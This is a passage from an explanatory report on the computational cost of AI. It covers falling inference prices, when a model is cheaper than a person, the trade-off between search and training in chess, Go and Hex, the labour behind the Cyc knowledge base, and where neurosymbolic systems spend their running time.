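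Price per token is misleading if a cheaper model needs more tokens, so Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of a complete benchmark run. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time, which they recovered from archived web pages for April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

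The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5, and 11.7-fold on the AIME, with an interval of 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points, the interval includes a price increase. Including models that weren't good value lowered all three rates. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

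To find out how much of this came from better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can run them. The cost of running these models on GPQA fell 4.6-fold a year, or about 3.2-fold after allowing for cheaper hardware. Adjusting instead by the 49% annual improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI now reports gives nearly the same result. The 3.2-fold figure is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho's group found for training. Neural networks have therefore been getting cheaper to run at this rate without any symbolic component.

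Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, reports a much slower fall. Zhu used posted prices and a capability scale built from many benchmarks to estimate how the price per token changed across the whole market at equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Most of the fall came from better new models entering at similar prices, while the prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Half of the fall occurred in two months, February and September 2025, and the price at equal capability did not fall between January and July 2026.

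The result also depends on which benchmarks define capability. Six of the ten that anchor Zhu's scale showed signs that models may have seen the test questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them and slowed the estimated fall to about 29% a year.

An earlier version of the paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November 2026. It used three series covering different months. The logarithm of the price rose by 0.31 a year in one, rose by 0.79 a year in another and fell by 0.48 a year in the third, and all three intervals included zero. The series relied on a single measurement of tokens per task from the summer of 2026, so they could not capture any change in a model's token use.

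The latest estimate, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, is that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu explains that this estimate is based on the cheapest route to each level across models, reasoning settings and token budgets since 2023. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models on that route, so they can't be used to test the estimate.

| What the price buys | Period | Fall per year | Time to a 100-fold fall |
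|---|---|---|---|
| A token from a model at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | 9- to 900-fold | 0.7 to 2.1 years |
| A benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
| A fixed level of performance by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| A token at equal capability, across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

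The last column also shows how long neural networks would take to match a hybrid that made inference 100 times cheaper. For a fixed task, two to three years is the most plausible estimate, because the estimates in that range count the tokens a model uses. Zhu's measure misses savings like the one on FrontierMath, where the newer model cost more per token but used about a ninth as many. But Zhu's index was flat in 2026, which is a reason not to assume that the fast declines will continue.

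### Why the frontier still gets more expensive

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The benchmark questions stayed the same, so the increase can't be due to larger tasks. The range is uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

The two trends are compatible because each new record requires much more inference. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs 100 times as much, running the best model costs ten times more. Combining the measured ranges suggests that a new record would cost 15 to 180 times as much as the previous year's record would cost on the same date. On GPQA, roughly half of the progress among the best-value models disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant. The effect was much smaller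 on the AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

Outside benchmarks, costs also rise because models take on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most of the recent progress probably doesn't come from an unsustainable increase in inference. A task that takes a person a week should use more tokens than one that takes an hour, and the person would also charge more for it.

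These trends imply that cost delays the use of new abilities. If an ability is 30 times too expensive when it first appears, a 5- to 10-fold annual fall in price makes it affordable in 1.5 to 2.1 years, while a 1.7-fold annual fall takes more than six years. Expensive inference can also slow the development of the next model, because RL consists largely of generating attempts, and developers have to run tests to see whether a change has worked.

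### When a model costs more than a person

Suppose that one attempt by a model costs c, checking the result costs v, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. A person would do the same task for h. Trying the model first saves money on average if

c + v < p × h

The condition is the same whether the user repeats failed attempts, assuming they are independent, or gives the failed tasks to a person.

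Ord's essay reports that in METR's tests, OpenAI's o3 could use about 16 million tokens per task and succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. At an assumed average price of 1 dollar per million tokens, an attempt costs up to 16 dollars, while a programmer paid 60 dollars an hour would cost 90 dollars. Even with half its attempts failing, the model saves money if checking each one takes less than about half an hour. On SWE-bench Verified, the most expensive runs cost thousands of dollars, but the test contains about 500 faults. A 5,000-dollar run therefore costs about 10 dollars per fault, the price of ten minutes of the programmer's time.

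Models have cost far more than people on some tasks. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which o3, at its highest setting, cost about $3,000 per task on ARC puzzles, which people can often solve in minutes. Newer models cost far less. In later tests, such as Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work, quality has been a greater obstacle than cost. Cheaper tokens don't help if a model has almost no chance of completing a task. Even a very cheap model can cost more than a person if checking its output takes almost as long as doing the work.

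The supply of chips may still limit how widely people can use the best models. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. If a new ability required 100 times as much inference per agent, the same memory would support only 0.3 to 1.7 million. Epoch AI has also warned of a shortage in which frontier models would become more expensive and most users would move to smaller ones.

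A symbolic checker could reduce the cost of a task even if the model did just as much inference. Suppose a person would charge 200 dollars for a proof, and a model finds it in 2% of attempts at 1 dollar each. If a mathematician has to check every attempt, at 30 dollars' worth of time each, a correct proof costs 1,550 dollars on average. With a proof checker that costs almost nothing to run, the average falls to about 50 dollars, though someone still has to state the theorem in the checker's language.

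## Chess and Go: search combined with learned evaluation

In board games, researchers can measure unusually clearly how much a symbolic component helps, because they can run the same neural network with and without search. They can also make a program stronger by either training it longer or letting it search longer, so they can measure how much search compute it takes to replace a given amount of training compute.

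### Two ways to search

A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each side, leads to about 30^6, or 729 million, positions. Alpha-beta search finds the same best move as an exhaustive search but skips branches that cannot change the result. Suppose White can play A or B, and Black has two replies to each. The program scores the positions after A at 3 and 5 in White's favour. Black would choose the 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply to B scores 2, so B is worth at most 2, and the program can reject B without examining the other reply. If it had started with B, it would have needed to examine all four positions. If the program always tried the best move first, the six-move search would examine only about 54,000 positions.

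Monte Carlo tree search instead grows the tree unevenly, one position at a time. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the version in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest value of

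Q + U, where U ∝ P/(1 + N)

Q is the average estimate so far for positions reached through that move, P is the network's probability for the move, and N is the number of earlier visits to it. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it visited most.

In an example with the same two moves, P is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and U equals P/(1 + N). The first simulation follows A, which the network scores as even (0). A's total is now 0.3, so the second simulation follows B, which the network scores at 0.5. The third follows B again, then Black's likeliest reply, and reaches a position scored at −0.3 for White. B's average drops to 0.1 and its total to 0.23, so the fourth simulation returns to A.

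### Fewer positions at a higher price

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on speed. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, it evaluated 200 million positions per second and ran at 11.38 billion FLOP per second. The FLOP figure is a poor measure of the computation used in the search, because most of the computing power came from 480 custom chess chips, which do hardly any floating-point arithmetic (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

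Twenty years later, the open-source program Stockfish still worked in much the same way. Its evaluation added up features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights that its developers had tuned partly by hand. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, replaced these features and weights with a network trained on games against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate 44 million chess games in nine hours, and 64 newer ones to train the network. AlphaZero chose each move in these games with a search of 800 simulations. Training then brought the network's move probabilities closer to how often the search had visited each move, and its estimates of the outcome closer to the games' actual results, so each round of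 search produced training data for a better network.

| Program | Hardware when playing | Positions per second | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 480 chess chips | 200 million | Hand-written |
| Stockfish 8, 2017 | 64 processor threads | 70 million | Hand-written |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 80,000 | Large neural network |

AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a 100-game match at a minute per move, winning 28 games and drawing 72. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75%. Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions per second, but AlphaZero did far more arithmetic on each one. Because the two programs ran on very different hardware, the match doesn't show which needed less compute.

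Silver and Hubert's group suggested that Monte Carlo search suits neural networks because it averages many estimates, so their errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search passes the most extreme estimate up the tree, along with its error. They also noted that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had been unable to compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations.

### Playing without search

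Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network played the move it rated most probable and had an Elo rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move on four TPUs, its rating was 5,185. The network alone was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using 176 GPUs. AlphaGo Lee (3,739) had used 48 TPUs. Better training therefore made AlphaGo Zero stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many TPUs, but it lost most of that strength without search.

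During training, a search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, five seconds allow 20,000 simulations, so searching added roughly 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

DeepMind later tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's assessment of a move. To play, the program scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. The table gives ratings from their tournament, which are not comparable with the Go ratings. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method.

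| Program | Move probabilities only | Estimates of positions or moves only | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| DeepMind's transformer | | 2,299 | |
| Stockfish 16 | | | 2,935 |

AlphaZero and Leela used 400 simulations per move, and Stockfish had 1.5 seconds per position. On the chess site Lichess, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may exploit the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

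The transformer saved little compute. Scoring 30 moves of 79 tokens each takes about 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP, by the usual rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP by a similar estimate, which is nearly a hundredth of Chinchilla's total, for a program that only plays chess. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical.

The project still relied on search. Stockfish supplied the 15.3 billion assessments in the training data, which would take one processor 8,864 days to compute. The transformer also tended to play aimlessly in won positions, where several moves looked equally good, so the program let Stockfish choose when the top five moves all had a predicted win chance above 99%. Leela's newer networks also reach grandmaster level from move probabilities alone, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*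 (2026), but they learned from games played with tree search. Both projects moved search computation from play to the preparation of training data.

A good evaluation can still reveal what a deep search misses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated its own position as easily winning. For over 100 moves, its assessment stayed at a level that normally means a 99% chance of winning, but the game was a draw.

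### Stockfish's small network

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network small enough to run on ordinary processors. The network is "efficiently updatable" because a chess move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the previous result instead of recalculating everything. This removed the speed problem that had held back earlier programs that combined alpha-beta search with neural networks. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the new version gained about 130 Elo points over the previous one. The previous version, which used a hand-written evaluation, was already 150 points stronger than the one AlphaZero had beaten.

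Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation as an alternative until version 16.1 removed it. Stockfish 17 analysed games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 at about the same quality, a gain of roughly 1.8-fold a year. This is slower than the roughly threefold yearly gains in language models, although chess programs had already been optimised for decades.

Stockfish has also won the latest major contests. It beat Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the final of season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (Chessdom, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*). In the season 29 final in April 2026, it beat Reckless 59 to 41 (Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum discussion) and won its twelfth title in a row (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*). Leela can still come out ahead in shorter events, and finished a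 point ahead of Stockfish 17 in one tournament (Chessdom, *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*).

Stockfish is probably the strongest program per unit of compute during play, since it usually beats Leela without needing a GPU. Nobody in these contests measured energy or cost per move, so the size of its advantage is unknown. Including training would also reduce the advantage. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network that another team trained and that takes more compute to run.

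### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how training compute and search compute substitute for each other in the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces and try to connect opposite sides of the board. The rules are simple, and changing the board's size changes the difficulty.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and played them against each other in about 700 million games. To anchor the ratings, he tested the best snapshots against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9.

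Between beginner level and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. Jones points out that it would also win two thirds of the time if each player just drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won.

Each extra row on the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Perfect play on a 9×9 board took one GPU nearly three hours. If the trend continued, a 19×19 board, the size used in Go, would take that GPU nearly 100,000 years. Combining learning with search does not remove the exponential growth in this case, although beating people requires much less than perfect play.

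All these results used 64-node searches. Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes and found that ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the search compute. In symbols, if T is the training compute and I is the search compute per move, strength stays constant along the curve

T^1.18 × I = constant

Suppose a program uses 100 units of computing to train and one unit per move to run. Training it with 1,000 units instead would reduce the computing per move to 1/15 of a unit, with the same strength. After about 960 moves, the savings would make up for the extra 900 units. More generally, a builder who wants a given strength over M moves minimises T + M × I, where T is the computing used for training and I is the computing used per move. The total is lowest when training uses 1.18 times as much computing as all the searching, so the design that needs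 the least computing splits the budget almost equally between them.

If the exchange rate applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero's network would have needed about 4,500 times as much training to match the full program in a single pass, without search. The original training took 40 days, so at the same pace this would have taken about 500 years. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the 512-node searches that Jones tested, and the true factor could be very different.

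Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take much less compute than gaining it through training, because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that later researchers found similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the measured trade-off between training and search comes from one game on one board. The trade-off is different for language models. By Ord's estimates for o1, ten times as much reinforcement learning replaced only about three times as much inference.

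### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from such cases that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason was that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers usually work as though they had a fixed amount of it, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge. He named two such methods, search and learning.

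Sutton accepted that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but he thought that in practice they compete for researchers' time. He also thought that adding knowledge complicates a method and makes it less able to benefit from extra compute. He wanted researchers to build in only "the meta-methods that can find and capture" the arbitrary complexity of the world.

Search is a symbolic method, and Sutton's chess example is the "massive, deep search" that defeated Kasparov, so his essay does not refute symbolic methods, although people often read it that way. He was arguing against knowledge that people write into a system, whether in symbols or in the design of a neural network. Search also explains less of the chess result than he suggests. *Deep Blue*, a set of slides on a paper by the machine's designers, lists the evaluation function, opening book and endgame databases alongside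 search as factors in the machine's success.

Later chess history supports Sutton on evaluation. People had refined hand-written evaluations for decades, but a learned one replaced them in Stockfish within four years. The history supports him less on search. When AlphaZero beat it, Stockfish used many hand-designed rules to decide which branches to cut or extend, several of them based on chess knowledge. AlphaZero used none of these, yet programs in the Stockfish tradition are ahead again. However, Stockfish's developers test changes in large numbers of games on volunteers' computers, so even the hand-designed parts were selected partly through a kind of search.

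Human design also improves the neural networks. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's transformers, which include adaptations to chess, outperform their own general-purpose transformers of similar size while using less compute. Built-in knowledge can therefore save compute for years, even if a general method eventually makes it unnecessary.

For the symbolic proposal, the lesson is that a search procedure is a safer choice than hand-written judgments about what is good or likely, the kind of knowledge that the Cyc project tried to collect on a huge scale. But Sutton's examples come from fields where search and learning work well. The economist Brad DeLong raises this limit in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a 2025 commentary on Sutton's essay, and asks which problems resemble search and learning closely enough for the lesson to apply.

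### Why games are favourable ground

The rules of chess and Go define exactly which moves are legal and what each move does. DeepMind gave AlphaZero these rules, and its search used them to generate each future position it considered without error. A program that plans a company's strategy has no such rules, so it must predict the result of each action, and its errors accumulate as it looks further ahead. Search over mathematical proofs is closer to chess in this respect, because a proof checker applies exact rules to every step.

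The rules also provide a simulator that takes almost no computing to run. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess. If each game had required a one-hour laboratory experiment, one laboratory working day and night would have taken about 5,000 years.

Finally, every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which the program can determine itself. The result is a reliable training signal that needs no human graders, and researchers can compare two methods by playing them against each other. The symbolic part also takes little work, since a programmer can write down the rules of chess quickly. Even so, Jones preferred Hex because the special rules of chess and Go, such as castling, make a program much more complicated and prone to bugs.

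## Cyc and the cost of symbolic knowledge and inference

Unlike chess, everyday life has no written set of rules. In 1984 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to record common sense as statements of logic, nearly all of them written by hand. Cyc shows how much effort it takes to create symbolic knowledge and how much computation it takes to reason with it.

### The plan and its price

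Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives examples of what the team entered: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. Books rarely state such things because every reader knows them, and Lenat thought a program needed them before it could read at all. For example, in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. He did not believe statistics about words could settle such cases. He planned to have about a million axioms written by hand and then, starting in the mid-1990s, have the system collect further knowledge by reading and learning.

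To find out what knowledge Cyc lacked, its staff picked random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. They then made each piece of knowledge as general as they could. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives an example. Cyc would have needed around a hundred million separate rules to cover facts such as "no moose is a mouse" for the 10,000 most common types of living thing. Instead, the staff linked Cyc to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other.

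By 1995 the Cyc team had put about 100 person-years into a million axioms. By 2023 it had spent 2,000 person-years. *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions and 200 million dollars. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly 12 minutes of labour per assertion by 1995 and 8 minutes, or about 7 dollars, over the whole project. These averages include work on Cyc's software, so they overstate the time spent writing assertions. But they suggest that decades of better tools made entering knowledge only somewhat faster.

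The sum is modest by the standards of recent AI. At the rental price assumed earlier for Grok 4, 200 million dollars would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, seven times GPT-4's training compute. Time was the greater problem. Cycorp, which took over the project in 1995, tried larger teams and generally found that they produced less in total, because the work lost coherence and the chains of reporting grew longer. Cycorp therefore could not speed up much by hiring, whereas a developer short of compute can buy more chips.

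The plan's second stage never replaced the first. In 1995 Lenat wrote that he had "very high" hopes for machine learning and language understanding over the next ten years, but in 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand before it went into Cyc.

### Why general reasoning was slow

Cyc's language, CycL, can express almost anything people say, including statements about beliefs and about other statements. Most assertions are true only by default and within a stated context, so Cyc can store the facts that there are no Jedi in the real world and several in *Star Wars*.

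Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with the question of whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. Cyc has rules that a daughter is a child, that people love their children, that a first step is an achievement, that the achievements of people we love make us happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, which takes fewer than ten steps.

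This is easy with six rules, but with tens of millions the program has to find the few that matter. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of new conclusions, and a few more steps could produce trillions of trillions. If 1,000 rules could apply at each step, there would be 10^24 possible eight-step arguments.

Most builders of symbolic systems avoid this by using a less expressive language. Cycorp kept the expressive language and gave up completeness, the guarantee that the program will find every conclusion that follows. It also added specialised reasoners to Cyc, which had 20 in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One solves quadratic equations with the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. A third handles questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way. This reasoner stores every "located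 in" pair in advance, so it needs one lookup where a general prover might follow dozens of links. Storing the pairs takes more memory, since a chain of 50 nested places has 49 direct links but 1,225 pairs.

Cyc still had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat eventually noticed that over a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out, and that this had been happening for decades. Around 2013 the team switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

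Cyc's speed came from special-purpose reasoners, which took additional human labour to write. When a new application ran too slowly, the team asked experts in that field how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another one based on the answer. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc could often build hundred-step arguments in seconds, but was still often too slow for conversation. Outsiders could do little to verify such claims, because the inference engine was proprietary and Cycorp published no results on public benchmarks.

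### Uses and verdicts

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that a company called Lucid was then selling Cyc's abilities. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic, a hospital group, on finding patients for clinical studies, and with banks and financial firms. Earlier uses of Cyc included a database on terrorism and interpreting search terms for the web portal Lycos.

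The Cyc project most relevant to the question of computing needs was in genetics, also with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistics linked mutations to diseases, but many of the links were noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. Lenat and Marcus say this was exponentially faster than asking Cyc to propose causal chains without guidance. They give no timings, but the claim is plausible because the statistics fixed both ends of each chain, which removed most of the search.

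Lenat and Marcus conclude that trustworthy AI will need both language models and something like Cyc. Stephen Wolfram, who built the question-answering system WolframAlpha, agreed in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* (2023) that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge of the world. Liu judges Cyc a failure because the breakthrough that Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it a "catastrophic failure". *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Cyc's aims, describes the project's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that its closed nature may be to blame.

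Secrecy can explain why few researchers built on Cyc, but not why Cyc never began to learn on its own. Lenat's pronoun examples also count against him, because language models trained on text now routinely resolve such pronouns without anyone writing axioms about police and demonstrators. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" would predict this outcome. Cyc still has one advantage, because it can show every step and source behind an answer.

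### What exact inference costs

Hybrid systems avoid some of Cyc's labour because a neural network learns perception and people write only a few rules. But combining uncertain perceptions with exact rules can take an enormous amount of computation. The standard illustration is digit addition, which was used to test DeepProbLog, a 2018 programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic. Each training example gives the system images of two handwritten numbers and their sum, but no labels for the individual digits.

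Suppose each number has one digit. The network gives the first image a 70% chance of being a 3 and a 30% chance of being an 8, and the second a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 40% chance of being a 6. The rule for addition then gives a 42% chance that the sum is 8 (0.7 × 0.6). If the correct sum is 8, only 3 + 5 fits, so training with the rule raises the probability of both readings without needing a label for either image.

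Two N-digit numbers have 10^(2N) joint readings, which is 100 for single-digit numbers, 100 million for four-digit numbers and 10^30 for fifteen-digit numbers. If the sum is known, each reading of the first number leaves at most one possibility for the second, but that still leaves up to 10^15 readings for fifteen-digit numbers. At a billion readings a second, a program would need more than eleven days for one training example.

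People add long numbers without any of this, by working from right to left and remembering only the carry. A program can do the same with probabilities. Let F_k(c) be the probability that the last k columns produce the correct digits of the sum and pass on a carry of c, which is 0 or 1. Let a_k(i) and b_k(j) be the network's probabilities that the digits in column k are i and j, and let s_k be the correct digit of the sum. Then

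F_k(c′) = Σ F_(k−1)(c) × a_k(i) × b_k(j)

where the sum runs over all c, i and j with i + j + c = s_k + 10c′. Each column has 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 combinations, so the total is 200N. For fifteen-digit numbers that is 3,000 combinations instead of 10^30, and the answer is exactly the same.

The shortcut works because one column affects the next only through the carry. Many rules require more information to pass between steps. Multiplication combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so a program that works through the columns has to store more and more as the numbers get longer.

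The general problem is called weighted model counting. A program considers all combinations of true and false for a set of statements, multiplies the probabilities within each combination, and adds up the results for the combinations that satisfy a formula. For example, if a burglary has a probability of 0.1, an earthquake has a probability of 0.2, and either sets off an alarm, the alarm goes off in three of the four combinations: both events (0.02), only the burglary (0.08) and only the earthquake (0.18). The alarm's probability is the sum of these, 0.28.

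Marra, Genevès and colleagues note in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. A method that was fast for every formula would also quickly solve all the well-known hard search problems, such as scheduling, because a count above zero shows that a solution exists. Computer scientists think no such method exists. So a builder can hope to find a shortcut for a particular set of rules, but not one that works for every set.

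### Where hybrids spend their time

Two groups measured how the running time of hybrid systems is split between their neural and symbolic parts, and their results look contradictory. Susskind, Arden and colleagues (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, profiled three systems and found that the neural part dominated in the two where they could separate the parts. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI*, profiled seven and found that the symbolic part took from about a quarter to nine tenths of the time.

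| System | Task | Symbolic share of running time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCL | Questions about images | 0.1% | Susskind and colleagues |
| NS-DR | Questions about videos | 0.3% | Susskind and colleagues |
| ZeroC | Recognising new visual concepts | 26.8% | Wan and colleagues |
| Logical Neural Network | Theorem proving | 45.4% | Wan and colleagues |
| Logic Tensor Network | Queries and reasoning | 52.0% | Wan and colleagues |
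| Neural Logic Machine | Sorting and path finding | 60.6% | Wan and colleagues |
| PrAE | Visual puzzles | 80.5% | Wan and colleagues |
| VSAIT | Converting images between domains | 83.7% | Wan and colleagues |
| NVSA | Visual puzzles | 92.1% | Wan and colleagues |

The difference comes mostly from what the symbolic part has to do. In NSCL, networks turn an image into a list of objects and a question into a short program, such as "select the metal objects, then count them". Running that program on a few objects takes 0.49 of the roughly 375 milliseconds. In NS-DR, a network that predicts collisions takes most of the 4.44 seconds, and the symbolic program takes 12.9 milliseconds. In NVSA, by contrast, the symbolic part solves puzzles by finding the rule behind a grid of shapes. It represents symbols as long lists of numbers and tests many candidate rules one after another.

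The two groups also separated neural from symbolic computation differently. Susskind and colleagues did not divide the Neural Logic Machine into parts, whereas Wan and colleagues classed 60.6% of its time as symbolic. Susskind's group had also replaced some of the original networks with newer ones. This probably doesn't affect their main result, because the slowest part of NSCL was the network that parsed questions, and the symbolic share would be below 1% even without it. Susskind's group expected the symbolic share to grow as researchers gave the symbolic part harder tasks.

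Wan and colleagues explain why NVSA's symbolic part is slow. It performs only 19% of the system's arithmetic but accounts for 92% of the running time, so each operation takes about 50 times as long as one in the neural part. Graphics processors are built for multiplying large matrices, which uses each number fetched from memory many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, for example, takes about 2 billion operations on 2 million input numbers. NVSA's symbolic operations use most numbers only once, so the chip spends its time waiting for memory. In the operations they examined, the arithmetic units were busy about 5% of the time, compared with 90% for matrix multiplication. FLOP counts would therefore badly understate the computing time this hybrid needs.

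Wan's group also warn that such systems will be hard to scale. When the puzzle grew from a 2 × 2 grid to a 3 × 3 grid, NVSA's running time rose fivefold, about the square of the increase in cells. The symbolic share of the running time fell from 91.6% to 87.4%, which implies that the symbolic part became 4.8 times slower and the neural part 7.5 times slower. Both parts scaled badly in this test, the neural part more so, but two grid sizes are too few to establish a trend.

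Neither study compares the total compute used by a hybrid with that used by a network that performs equally well. NVSA took 380 seconds on a desktop graphics card for its puzzle task, which is far from real time. But Wan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 98.8% for it on such reasoning tasks, compared with 53.4% for an ordinary image network and 89.0% for GPT-4. Susskind and colleagues report that NSCL stayed accurate when trained on a tenth of the usual data, while two purely neural systems did much worse. Training on fewer examples could take less compute, but Susskind and colleagues did not measure this.

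The profiles do show where improvement would help. By Amdahl's law, making NVSA's neural part infinitely fast would speed up the system by only 9%. In NSCL, speeding up the symbolic part would make no noticeable difference. Wan's group designed a chip for the kind of operations NVSA uses, so part of NVSA's running time is due more to today's hardware than to the method itself.

### Ways to reduce the cost

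In a paper written after a workshop in October 2026, Marra and colleagues describe how researchers try to reduce the computation that symbolic inference needs. One approach stops before the answer is exact. A program might find readings with a total probability of 0.42 that satisfy the rules and others with a total of 0.30 that break them. The true probability that the rules are satisfied then lies between 0.42 and 0.70, and the program can continue until the range is narrow enough or time runs out. Other methods learn from a sample of the possible explanations, which takes less computation but gives up the guaranteed bounds.

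Researchers can also compile the rules once into a circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, and KLay reorganises such circuits so that graphics processors can run many parts at once. This works well if the circuit is small, as it is for the rules of addition. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the formula that expresses the rules, and a faster processor hardly helps. If each further variable doubles the circuit, a hundredfold speed-up allows fewer than seven more variables in the same time.

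In amortized inference, a neural network learns to predict the results of symbolic inference from many simulated examples. Later queries need only a pass through the network. This saves computation overall if there are many similar queries, but it moves computation from symbolic inference back to neural network training, and the network's answers are approximate.

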